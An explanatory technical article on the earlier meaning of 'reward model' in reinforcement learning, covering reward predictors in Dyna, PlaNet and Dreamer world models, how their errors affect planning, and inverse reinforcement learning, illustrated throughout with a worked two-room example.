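# The earlier meaning of "reward model" in reinforcement learning

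## What a reward model was in early reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the agent's environment sends after each action. Long before large language models became widespread, "reward model" could mean a reward predictor, which is an agent's learned estimate of the reward its environment is about to give. The environment supplies the actual reward at every step, so the predictor has a true number to match. Since the spread of large language models, the term has usually meant a preference scorer, a network that developers train on human comparisons to give higher scores to the outputs people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses those scores as the reward.

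### Reward, return and value

At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action according to a rule called its policy. The environment responds with a reward and a new state. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto place the reward outside the agent even when the agent knows exactly how it is determined. They reason that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. A reward predictor is part of the agent, so an error in it may make the agent plan badly but does not change the task.

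The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The value of a state under a given policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy.

A world with two rooms, A and B, shows how reward differs from value. The agent has two actions, "stay" and "move", and both always work. It receives a reward of 0 for each step it spends in A and 1 for each step it spends in B, whichever action it takes. The discount factor is 0.9. An agent that always stays in B gets a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From A, the best action is to move, which gives a reward of 0 now and puts the agent in B one step later, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under the best policy, A therefore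 has a value of 9 although its reward is 0, and B has a value of 10 although its reward is 1.

| Room | Action | Reward | Next room | Return if the agent acts well afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | A | 8.1 |
| A | move | 0 | B | 9 |
| B | stay | 1 | B | 10 |
| B | move | 1 | A | 9.1 |

A perfect reward predictor for this world outputs 0 for A and 1 for B. A value function, which assigns each state its value, outputs 9 for A and 10 for B. Because the value function covers the whole future rather than one step, A can give no reward and still be worth almost as much as B. Values also change with the agent's policy and the discount factor, while the correct reward predictions remain 0 and 1. If the agent always moves, A is worth about 4.74 and B about 5.26. If it always stays, A is worth 0 and B is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.5, A is worth 1 and B is worth 2 under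 the best policy.

Sutton and Barto write in their opening chapter, *Introduction*, that rewards are primary and values are secondary, because values are predictions of rewards. Agents still choose actions based on values, which are much harder to estimate than rewards.

### Learning with a model and without one

An agent can learn values without ever predicting a reward. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, an estimate of the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. When the agent takes action a, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it shifts Q(s, a) some way towards a target:

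$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

In model-free learning, the agent uses each reward in one calculation and then discards it. In model-based learning, the agent first learns how the environment behaves and then uses that knowledge to work out a policy. In their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore define the model as knowledge of two functions, one giving the probability of each next state and the other giving the reward. They criticize model-free methods for using their data extremely inefficiently, and recommend learning a model when computation is plentiful and real experience is hard to get.

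With a small number of states, an agent can learn the reward half of a model by averaging the rewards it has received for each state and action. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), those averages converge on the true reward function as the samples accumulate. In the two rooms, a single visit is enough. If B instead gave a reward of 2 or 0 on the toss of a coin, four visits might yield 2, 0, 2 and 2. The agent would then predict 1.5, although the true average is 1, and would need more visits to correct its estimate.

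Deciding how to use the model is harder. In the simplest scheme, certainty equivalence, the agent updates its estimates after every step, solves the whole decision problem as though the estimates were correct, and acts on the solution. This takes a great deal of computation even for fairly small problems.

### Dyna

*Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) describes Dyna, in which an agent applies the same learning rule to real experience and to experience generated by a learned world model. Sutton intended this model "to mimic the one-step input-output behavior of the real world". The real world responds to an action with a next state and a reward, so the model has to output both, which means it includes a reward predictor.

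Suppose a Dyna agent using the Q-learning rule starts in room A with every Q-value at zero and an empty model. For simplicity, let each update replace the old Q-value with the target. The agent moves to B and receives a reward of 0. Q(A, move) stays at 0 because the Q-values in B are still 0, and the model gains its first entry, which records that moving from A gives a reward of 0 and leads to B. The agent then stays in B and receives a reward of 1. Q(B, stay) rises to 1, and the model gains a second entry, which records that staying in B gives a reward of 1 and leads to B.

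Before it acts again, the agent practises on simulated steps. It picks a state and action that it has already tried, such as staying in B, looks up the predicted reward and next room, and applies the learning rule as if the step had just happened. This raises Q(B, stay) to 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and a second simulated step raises it to 2.71. If the agent then draws "move" in A, the model predicts a reward of 0 and room B, so Q(A, move) becomes 0 + 0.9 × 2.71, or about 2.44. The agent has learned, without returning to A, that moving from there leads to reward. After n updates Q(B, stay) is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), so 44 updates bring it within one per cent of 10, and 43 of those can be simulated. A plain Q-learner would have to take all 44 steps in B, and its Q(A, move) would stay at 0 until it went back to A and moved again.

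Sutton tested a variant, Dyna-AHC, which stores its policy separately from its values. The agent had to cross a maze on a 6-by-9 grid, with a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other move. Sutton let it take 0, 10 or 100 simulated steps for each real one and averaged the results over 100 runs. Halfway through the second trip, the agent without simulation had learned only the last move before the goal, while the agent with 100 simulated steps was already extending its policy back towards the start. By its fourth trip, the agent with 100 simulated steps had generally found the shortest path. Sutton and Barto later ran the Q-learning version on a similar maze. In *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, they report that it reached near-optimal performance in about 25 trips with no simulated steps, about five with 5 per real step, and three with 50.

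### When the predictions are wrong

A maze that never changes makes the method look better than it is, because everything the agent records in the model is correct. In other environments, the agent has to plan with missing or outdated entries, and the direction of the error matters more than its size.

Suppose the model wrongly predicts a reward of 1 for staying in A. Planning then values staying at 10 and moving at 9, so the agent stays, receives 0 and corrects the entry. Sutton and Barto point out that the agent tends to discover optimistic errors like this, because it seeks the predicted reward and fails to get it. Now suppose the agent has settled in B and the reward for staying in A rises to 2 a step. Staying in A would be worth 20, and moving there from B would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. But the model still predicts 0 for A, so planning values the move at 9.1, below the 10 for staying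 in B. The agent therefore remains in B, however much more planning it does.

Sutton produced the same failure in a maze by opening a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Of three Dyna agents, only Dyna-Q+ found it. Dyna-Q+ added a bonus to the reward in each update, and the bonus grew with the time since the agent had last actually tried the action. The bonus slightly lowered the rate at which Dyna-Q+ collected reward while the maze stayed the same.

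R-MAX, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, builds a similar optimism into the model. Until the agent has tried an action in a state often enough, the model predicts that the action will give the highest possible reward and leave the state unchanged. In the two-room example, the model therefore predicts a reward of 10 for an untried "move" out of A, so the agent tries it. Sutton's Dyna-Q experiments instead started with a model in which an untried action gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. If an agent in A happens to stay, that model still predicts no reward anywhere, so the agent can reach B only by chance or by following a bonus.

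### A matrix and a vector

Precup and Sutton, in *Multi-time Models for Temporally Abstract Planning* (1997), gave the two halves of a world model a compact form. Their model of an action a consists of a matrix $P_a$, which predicts the next state, and a vector $g_a$, which holds one expected reward for each state:

$$g_a(s) = E[\,r_{t+1} \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,]$$

In words, $g_a(s)$ is the average reward on the next step, given that the agent is in state s and takes action a. The matrix contains the transition probabilities already multiplied by the discount factor. For the two rooms, in the order A, B, the reward vector is (0, 1) for both actions. The matrix for "move" has the rows (0, 0.9) and (0.9, 0), and the matrix for "stay" has the rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). The best values v* then have to satisfy

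$$v^* = \max_a \{\, g_a + P_a v^* \,\}$$

With v* = (9, 10), "move" gives (9, 9.1) and "stay" gives (8.1, 10). The larger entry is 9 for room A and 10 for room B, which matches v*.

Precup and Sutton wanted this form because it also fits actions that last many steps, such as walking to the next room. For these, g predicts the discounted reward the agent collects along the way. For example, the compound action "move to B, then stay for two steps", begun in A, has a reward entry of 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. After three steps the agent is in B, where the discounted value of the remaining future is 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, so the total is again 9. A reward prediction is clearly distinct from a value for single steps, but the distinction weakens as actions get longer, because g includes more of the future reward, and for an action that never ended g would be the value.

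Adding room-to-room actions made planning faster. In a grid of four rooms, planning with only single moves spread knowledge of the goal by one cell per round of computation. With room-to-room actions added, planning found the best policy from every cell within six rounds.

### What the phrase referred to

Precup and Sutton called their vector a "reward prediction". Kaelbling and colleagues wrote "reinforcement function", and Sutton's 1990 paper has only a world model, with reward among its outputs. The label "reward model" was sometimes applied later, as when Abel, Winder and colleagues referred to Precup and Sutton's two parts as a "transition and reward model" in *The Expected-Length Model of Options* (2019).

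Others did use the phrase in exactly this sense at the time. *Multiple Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Doya, Samejima and colleagues, 2002) describes a controller made of several modules, each with a "reward model", a value function and a model of the dynamics. The reward model learns from the difference between the predicted and actual immediate reward, while the value function learns from an error that also includes the estimated value of the next state. To rate an action, the controller adds the predicted reward to the discounted value of the predicted next state. The paper introduces the term without comment, which suggests that its readers already knew it, but it is unclear who used it first.

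"Reward model" could also mean the true reward rule in a problem's definition, rather than an estimate of it. Price and Boutilier use both senses within a few paragraphs of *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2003). They refer to the exact "reward model R" that an agent would need to compute an optimal policy, and then to the "estimated rewards model" that it learns from experience. Elsewhere in the paper they call R a "reward function", the term that Andrew Ng, Stuart Russell and most others working on inverse reinforcement learning also used for what they inferred from expert behaviour.

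The term still has more than one meaning. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) define the reward model as the part of the problem that specifies the reward for each state and action, but they also apply the name to rewards learned from demonstrations and from human preferences. The predictive sense survives mainly in work descended from Dyna, including world models such as PlaNet and Dreamer, where it often gets little attention. *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online* (2024), a paper on Dyna-style agents, explains in detail how to learn to predict the next state, but notes that "reward model learning" is a similar regression and omits it for brevity.

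## Predicting the environment's reward in world models

A table of predicted rewards, like the one in Dyna, works only if the agent keeps returning to the same states. An agent that sees through a camera almost never receives the same image twice. World models for such agents instead use neural networks, which compress past observations into a latent state, a short list of numbers, and predict later latent states from it. Many, but not all, of these models also predict the reward. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) noted that research on learned models often left the reward out or assumed that the agent already knew the reward function.

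### PlaNet

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, built PlaNet, an agent that controls simulated robots from camera images. An encoder estimates the current latent state $s_t$ from past images and actions, and a transition model predicts the next latent state after a given action. An observation model reconstructs the image from the latent state. The reward predictor, which the paper calls a "reward model", is a small network that reads the latent state and outputs a probability distribution over the reward:

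$$r_t \sim p(r_t \mid s_t)$$

The distribution is a Gaussian, or bell curve. The network outputs its mean, $\hat r(s_t)$, and the variance is always 1. Training makes the rewards recorded in past episodes as probable as possible, so the loss for one recorded reward is

$$-\ln p(r_t \mid s_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_t - \hat r(s_t))^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

The last term is a constant, so only the squared error depends on the prediction. If the predictor outputs 0.8 in room B of the two-room example, where the recorded reward is 1, the squared-error term is ½ × (1 − 0.8)² = 0.02. When one latent state has led to different rewards, the loss is lowest if the predictor outputs their average, which is also what a tabular agent computes by counting.

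PlaNet chooses actions by planning, without a policy network or value function. At every step, it draws a batch of random action sequences. For each sequence, the transition model rolls the latent state forward, and the planner adds up the mean rewards output by the reward predictor. The planner then draws a new batch that resembles the best-scoring sequences and repeats this for several rounds. It executes the first action of the result and plans again from the next image. Because the reward depends only on the latent state, the planner can score thousands of sequences per step without generating images. The observation model is used only to train the latent state.

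In the two rooms, a PlaNet-style planner that starts in A and looks three steps ahead gives "move, stay, stay" a score of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. "Stay, move, stay" scores 1 and "stay, stay, stay" scores 0, so the agent moves. If the planner looked only one step ahead, every sequence would score 0 and moving would rank no higher than staying, because PlaNet doesn't count rewards beyond its planning horizon.

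### Dreamer

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dreamer, which keeps PlaNet's world model and adds a policy and a value function that both read the latent state. The world model generates imagined 15-step rollouts, starting from latent states in the agent's recorded experience. The reward predictor supplies a reward for each step, and the value function estimates the rewards that would follow. With accurate predictions, even a one-step rollout from room A yields the full value of moving, which is 9.

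Dreamer improves the policy with gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. An action affects the next latent state, which affects the predicted reward and value. Each link in this chain is a neural network, so the program can work backwards from the predicted return through the action to the policy's parameters, then shift them in the direction that raises the predicted return. In the two rooms, a policy that leaves A with probability p and acts well afterwards has a predicted return of 9p + 8.1(1 − p). This has a slope of 0.9, so the update raises p. The world model stays fixed during these updates. The recorded rewards train the predictor, and the policy learns only from the predictor's output.

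Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer on 20 visual control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which an agent makes simulated bodies balance, swing or run for a maximum score of 1,000 per task. After 5 million environment steps, Dreamer averaged 823 and PlaNet 332. D4PG, the best model-free agent, averaged 786 after 100 million steps. PlaNet and Dreamer learn the same world model, so the gap between them comes from how each uses the predicted rewards. Dreamer's lead was clearest on tasks where rewards come long after the actions that produce them.

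### Dreamer 4

The original Dreamer learns to predict rewards from the start. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which first learns a world model from video of the game Minecraft, without any rewards. The researchers then add a policy head, which learns to imitate the human players in the videos, and a reward head, which is a small network attached to the large one. From each moment in a recording, the reward head predicts the current reward and the rewards up to eight steps ahead.

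The reward head has an output format called "symexp twohot". Instead of one number, it outputs a probability for each value on a fixed list of possible rewards. The values lie close together near zero and far apart further out, because they come from applying the function

$$\text{symexp}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,(e^{|x|} - 1)$$

to evenly spaced numbers. For example, 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 1.72, 6.39 and 19.09. A recorded reward of 1 falls between the first two, so the training target puts a weight of 0.58 on 1.72 and 0.42 on 0, which averages to 1. The head learns to match these two weights, hence "twohot", and its prediction is the probability-weighted average of the list. Under squared error, a reward of 300 can produce far larger updates than a reward of 1 and drown it out. Here the target weights always add up to 1, whatever the size of the reward.

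In the last phase, the policy trains on imagined rollouts, with rewards from the reward head. It never plays the real game during training. Dreamer 4 no longer passes gradients through the predicted rewards. Instead, it makes an imagined action more likely if the return that followed was above the value estimate and less likely if it was below, regardless of the size of the difference. A penalty grows as the policy departs from a frozen copy of the imitation policy, much like the penalty developers use in RLHF.

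The training data are 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, which OpenAI had collected along with a record of events such as mining a log or crafting a tool. Hafner and colleagues wrote the reward rule themselves instead of taking a running score from the game. They defined 20 tasks and used the recorded events to mark when a player completed one, so the reward is either present or absent, and usually absent. The reward head is still trained to match a definite number at every step, and nobody had to judge which of two outcomes was better.

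They evaluated each agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes that began in a random world with an empty inventory. A fixed list of subtasks guided the agent towards a diamond. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get one.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, a vision-language model, trained to imitate players | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
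| Dreamer 4 before training on imagined rollouts | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Training against the learned reward barely changed the success rate for the stone pickaxe, which the imitation policy could already make, but raised the rate for the iron pickaxe by about 70 per cent. The agent obtained diamonds in seven episodes. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds from recorded data alone, though earlier agents had learned to do it by playing the game.

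### Whether predicting reward is enough

PlaNet and the first Dreamer learn their latent states partly by reconstructing images, yet the planner or policy uses only rewards and values. In *Learning Latent State Spaces for Planning through Reward Prediction* (2019), Havens, Nagarajan and colleagues argued that reconstructing images is unnecessary. They trained the encoder, the transition model and the reward predictor on a single loss, the average squared error of the predicted rewards over the next H steps. They proved that if this loss is at most ε² on every possible H-step trajectory, a planner using the model gets a return within 2ε√H of the best achievable over H steps. With ε = 0.1 and their horizon of 12 steps, this bound is about 0.7.

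In their main test, Havens and colleagues showed the agent several pendulums at once and rewarded it for swinging up only one. With one pendulum, a model trained to predict rewards and a model trained to predict the whole state both scored about −138, where scores closer to zero are better. With 15 pendulums, the reward-trained model scored −185 and the state-trained model −922. The setup favours reward prediction because the latent state was kept at three numbers throughout, enough to describe the one pendulum that matters but not all 15, which take 45. Most of the tests also gave the agent exact positions and speeds instead of images.

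Hafner and colleagues found the opposite with Dreamer, which learns from images. They compared three ways to train the latent state. Image reconstruction worked best on most tasks, and reward prediction alone was not sufficient. They agreed that rewards should be enough in principle, given a large and varied dataset, but expected problems with limited data and rare rewards.

A wider comparison by Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020), *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, helps to explain the disagreement. They paired five kinds of world model with the same planner on seven visual control tasks. One kind predicted only rewards, and the other four also predicted images. When each agent gathered its own data, the reward-only model consistently did worse. The researchers then trained every model on the pooled data from all the agents. The reward-only model still scored only 217 on a running task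 where the others scored between 282 and 503. But on two tasks with sparse rewards, reaching a target and catching a ball in a cup, it scored 996 and 985, about as well as the rest. The reward-only model could therefore handle rare rewards once the data contained enough successes, though a weak agent may never collect enough on its own.

The theorem and the experiments are compatible because Havens and colleagues assume a predictor that is already accurate on every trajectory, including ones absent from the data, and the experiments show how hard it is to train one. A reward gives the network one number per step to learn from, while a 64-by-64 colour image gives it 12,288. Accurate rewards are enough for planning, but a latent state that yields them is usually easier to learn from images, unless most of what the agent sees is irrelevant to its task.

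Babaeizadeh and colleagues also found that a more accurate reward predictor does not always make a better agent. On the pooled data, models with lower reward error usually scored higher. When each agent gathered its own data, that correlation mostly disappeared, and image error was more closely related to the score. They suspect that a predictor that closely fits familiar states and underestimates reward elsewhere keeps leading the planner back to the familiar states.

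### Missed rewards

Many tasks give a reward only at the moment of success, and a predictor trained with squared error can learn to ignore it. Suppose the reward is 1 at step 4 and 0 at all other steps. A predictor that outputs the 1 one step late is wrong at steps 4 and 5, for a total squared error of 2. A predictor that always outputs 0 is wrong only at step 4, for a total of 1. If the images just before and after the reward look nearly identical, always predicting 0 is safer.

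Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023), in *DreamSmooth*, found this pattern in DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. Its reward predictor missed most of the rewards in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. In a robot task with three stages, it did not reliably predict the reward for the second stage, and the agent never got past the first. Enlarging the predictor made almost no difference. Training it more often on the rare rewards helped, but less than the remedy Lee and colleagues proposed.

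Their remedy, DreamSmooth, spreads each recorded reward over neighbouring steps before training and keeps the total the same. If the reward of 1 becomes ⅓ at each of steps 3, 4 and 5, a prediction with the right shape but one step late has a squared error of 2 × 1/9, or about 0.22. Predicting 0 throughout gives an error of 3 × 1/9, or about 0.33, so a slightly late prediction is now better than predicting no reward. Smoothing also helped when the researchers replaced DreamerV3's twohot loss with squared or absolute error, which suggests that the output format alone does not solve the problem.

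With smoothing, agents learned three robot and vehicle tasks faster and better, and did about as well as before on standard benchmarks. In Crafter, the predictor became more accurate for 15 of 19 achievements, but the agent scored worse than plain DreamerV3 when the smoothing spread rewards both backwards and forwards in time. Lee and colleagues attribute this to false predictions of reward. When rewards are spread backwards, the predictor must predict a reward before the agent earns it, and in a game with many possible rewards it often predicts one that never comes. A version that only delays rewards avoided the drop, and Lee and colleagues proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

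### States that cannot occur

A reward predictor is trained on states from the environment, but during planning it receives states from the transition model, and these contain errors. Talvitie illustrates the problem with Shooter, a simple video game in which a ship fires at targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 for an ordinary hit or 20 for a bullseye. The transition model predicts each pixel from a small patch around it, and the patch is too small to include both the top of a target and the bullet beneath it. After a bullseye, the model generates a garbled explosion that never appears in the real game.

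No amount of recorded play shows what reward that image should have. The game's exact reward function doesn't help either, since it can assign any number to an impossible state and still be correct everywhere in the game. For planning, the best answer is 20, because the real outcome was a bullseye. In the two rooms, the equivalent would be a model that outputs a blur of A and B after "move". The agent is really in B, so the useful prediction is 1, but a predictor trained on clean examples of each room might output anything.

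Talvitie therefore measures error in a different way. The environment and the model start in the same state and receive the same actions. At each step, the measure compares the reward R that the environment gives in its real state s with the reward $\hat R$ that the predictor outputs for the model's state z:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, E\big[\,|R(s_t, a_t) - \hat R(z_t, a_t)|\,\big]$$

Talvitie calls this the hallucinated reward error and proves that it bounds the error in the model's values, assuming a deterministic environment and rollouts whose actions do not depend on the state. Unlike the usual bound, which treats every wrong state as a complete failure, this one counts a wrong state as harmless if its predicted reward is right. It also suggests training the reward predictor on the model's own flawed states, each paired with the reward the environment gave at that step. In Talvitie's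 experiments, this training could greatly improve control when the transition model was flawed, whereas planning with the game's true reward function could fail badly.

### Errors that planning seeks out

Suppose the predictor in the two rooms outputs 1.2 for A instead of 0 and is right about B. Staying in A now looks worth 1.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 12, while moving to B and staying there looks worth 1.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.2. The agent therefore stays in A and gets a return of 0 instead of the 9 it would get by moving. An agent already in B would leave, because going to A looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8 and staying in B only 10. If the prediction for A is x, staying in A looks worth 10x and moving looks worth x + 9, so the error does no harm as long as x is below 1.

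A planner that picks the best of thousands of action sequences tends to pick ones whose rewards the model overestimates, so even rare overestimates can lead to bad plans. Hafner and colleagues gave this as one reason to include randomness in PlaNet's transition model, since a planner can easily exploit inaccuracies in a model that predicts only one future.

A Dyna agent soon corrects such a mistake by acting on it, but Dreamer 4 trains offline and gets no new rewards from the game. Its penalty for departing from the imitation policy limits the effect of such mistakes by keeping the agent close to the human players' behavior, for which the dataset has reward labels. If the players almost always left A, a policy that stays there incurs a large penalty.

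### Reward error and dynamics error

A bad plan can come from wrong rewards or from wrong predictions of the next state. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate the two. For any given policy, they bound the gap between its true return J and its return $\hat J$ in the learned model:

$$|J - \hat J| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + \frac{\gamma k L_r}{1-\gamma k L_f}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\right), \qquad k = 1 + L_\pi$$

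Here $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the largest errors in the predicted reward and in the predicted next state. The constants $L_r$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ limit how sharply the reward, the next state and the policy's action can change as their inputs change. The bound holds for deterministic environments when $\gamma k L_f < 1$, so that small errors fade instead of growing along a rollout.

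In the two rooms with perfect dynamics, only the reward error contributes to the bound. A reward error of 1.2 allows a gap of up to 1.2 / 0.1 = 12 between the predicted and true return, which is exactly the gap for staying in A. The bound held in all 525 configurations that Timor and colleagues tested, but in the median case it was about 65 times larger than the actual gap.

Timor and colleagues also ask how to divide a budget between examples of state transitions and examples of rewards. The question matters when transitions are cheap and someone has to label the rewards, but not when the environment supplies a reward with every step. In one synthetic environment, ten times as much data cut the reward error by a factor of about 9 and the dynamics error by a factor of about 1.3. The model predicts a single number for the reward but a list of numbers for the next state. In their formula, the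 best ratio of transitions to reward labels grows with the price of a label and with the ratio of the remaining dynamics error to the remaining reward error. Since reward error falls faster, a larger share should go to transitions as the budget grows. At the measured rates, ten times as many reward labels would call for about 58 times as many transitions. The formula predicts the direction of such changes more reliably than the ratio itself, which it overestimated by a factor of nearly 2,000 in one set of tests with worst-case constants.

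Averaging over more rollouts reduces the effect of random reward errors but not of systematic ones. Timor and colleagues show that random errors that average zero leave the expected policy gradient unchanged and only add noise, which shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. If the predictions for room A scatter evenly around 0, enough imagined rollouts will still lead the agent to B, but if they are always 1.2, more rollouts only make it more certain to stay in A.

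## Recovering a reward function from expert behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. A reward predictor needs a recorded reward for every step it learns from, but inverse reinforcement learning can be applied where no rewards were recorded, such as when a person drives a car. Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998) as finding the reward function an agent is maximizing, given its behaviour, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Researchers usually call the observed agent the expert.

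Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) gives two reasons to recover a reward function from behaviour. The first is apprenticeship learning, in which a machine acquires a skill from demonstrations. Most people can demonstrate good driving, but few could write down exactly how much a safe distance should count against speed. The second is to find out what a natural system optimizes. For example, a biologist might want to know how a foraging bee weighs nectar against distance and predators.

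### Which rewards fit the behaviour

In the simplest case, the observer knows how every action changes the state and what the expert does in every state. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that a vector R can list it. The matrix $P_\pi$ holds the transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and $P_a$ holds those for always taking action a. Neither includes the discount factor here. The values V under the expert's policy satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, which gives

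$$V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$$

where I is the identity matrix. Taking action a once and then returning to the expert's policy is worth $R + \gamma P_a V$. The policy is optimal if this never beats $R + \gamma P_\pi V$ in any state. R appears on both sides and γ is positive, so both drop out and leave Ng and Russell's condition:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

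In the two-room example, the expert moves from A to B and stays there. Its policy gives V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B) and V(B) = 10R(B). In both rooms, the expert's action leads to B and the alternative leads to A, so the condition requires V(B) − V(A) ≥ 0. This simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A).

The true reward, (0, 1), passes the test. So does (−5, −4), which penalises every step but penalises B less. The all-zero reward also passes, because it makes every policy optimal.

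Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying a state reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, doesn't change the best policy in any environment. They compare the choice between such rewards to paying an agent in dollars or cents. With only two rooms, every reward that ranks B above A is a rescaled and shifted version of (0, 1), so constant rewards are the only misleading answers.

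A third room makes the problem harder. Suppose the agent can go directly between any two of A, B and C, and the expert always heads for B. The rewards (0, 1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1, 0) both fit this behaviour, but if B were locked, the agent would go to C under the first and to A under the second. Amin and Singh propose watching the same expert in several environments. Locking B would show which of the other rooms the expert prefers, and a choice between C for certain and a gamble on A or B would show how strongly. They prove that an observer who can freely choose the transition probabilities needs only a logarithmic number of such experiments to identify any non-constant reward, up to scale and shift.

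### Choosing one reward

With a single environment, the observer needs some other way to choose. Ng and Russell prefer rewards that make the expert's action clearly better than the next-best one, and they penalize large rewards. Their method maximizes

$$\sum_s \min_{a \ne \pi(s)} \big[(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R\big](s) \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

subject to the optimality condition and a limit on the size of each reward. The first sum is the margin over the next-best action, added up over the states, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

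In the two rooms, the margin is R(B) − R(A) in each room. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the objective is

$$2\,[R(B) - R(A)] - \lambda\,[\,|R(A)| + |R(B)|\,]$$

The reward (−1, 1) scores 4 − 2λ and the all-zero reward scores 0, so the programme returns (−1, 1) when λ is below 2 and zeros when it is above 2. The true reward scores 2 − λ, so the programme never selects it when λ is below 2, but (−1, 1) is the true reward doubled and lowered by 1. Larger problems also have a threshold above which the answer is zero, and Skanda Vaidyanath's review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommends a penalty just below it. This kind of penalty tends to leave only a few states with a non-zero reward. That makes the result easier to read, but it is not evidence that the expert's own reward was so simple.

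Ng and Russell tested their methods on small problems with known rewards. One was a 5-by-5 grid with a goal in the corner, where each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction. Another was the mountain-car task, in which a car must reach the top of a hill and receives −1 per step until it does. The car's state includes its position and velocity, but the recovered reward had to be built from 26 bell-shaped functions of position alone. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public reimplementation by the GitHub user Shaz-5, the method closely approximated the true reward in the grid and captured its structure in the mountain-car task.

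Usually the observer has only some recorded trajectories, not the expert's full policy. For this case, Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed or lane. The algorithm starts with the expert's trajectories and one random policy, and looks for weights under which the expert earns more reward than that policy. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the policies the expert is compared with, and searches for new weights. In each comparison, the search penalises a shortfall by the expert twice as heavily as it rewards a lead of the same size.

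### Matching the expert without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an apprentice can do without the true reward. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The return of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where

$$\mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

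is the policy's feature expectations, or how much of each feature it collects, with later steps discounted. If two policies have the same feature expectations, they earn the same return whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations lie within a distance ε of each other, their returns differ by at most ε, provided the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1.

Suppose the two features indicate whether the agent is in room A or room B. Starting from A, the expert's feature expectations are (1, 9), because it spends one step in A and then stays in B. An apprentice that always stays in A has (10, 0). The algorithm takes the difference, (−9, 9), and scales it to length 1 to get the weights. The best policy for those weights moves to B and stays there, which matches the expert exactly. In larger problems, the algorithm repeats these steps and may have to mix several policies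 by choosing one at random at the start. Abbeel and Ng prove a limit on the number of rounds that depends on the number of features but not on the number of states.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 128-by-128 grids divided into 64 regions, only a few of which gave a reward. It came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations, far fewer than methods that copied the expert's actions directly needed. One of the researchers also demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator, for two minutes each. The algorithm reproduced all five, including one in which the driver hit as many cars as possible. In that style, the demonstrator collided in 11.7 per cent of the recorded steps and the algorithm in 13.3 per cent.

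The recovered weights reflected the expert's preferences less accurately than the learned driving did. In the "nice" style, the driver preferred the middle lane to the left lane, yet the two lanes received almost identical weights, 0.0078 and 0.0077. In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, but the weight on collisions was slightly positive. Abbeel and Ng guarantee only that the policy will do about as well as the expert, not that the weights will show what the expert values.

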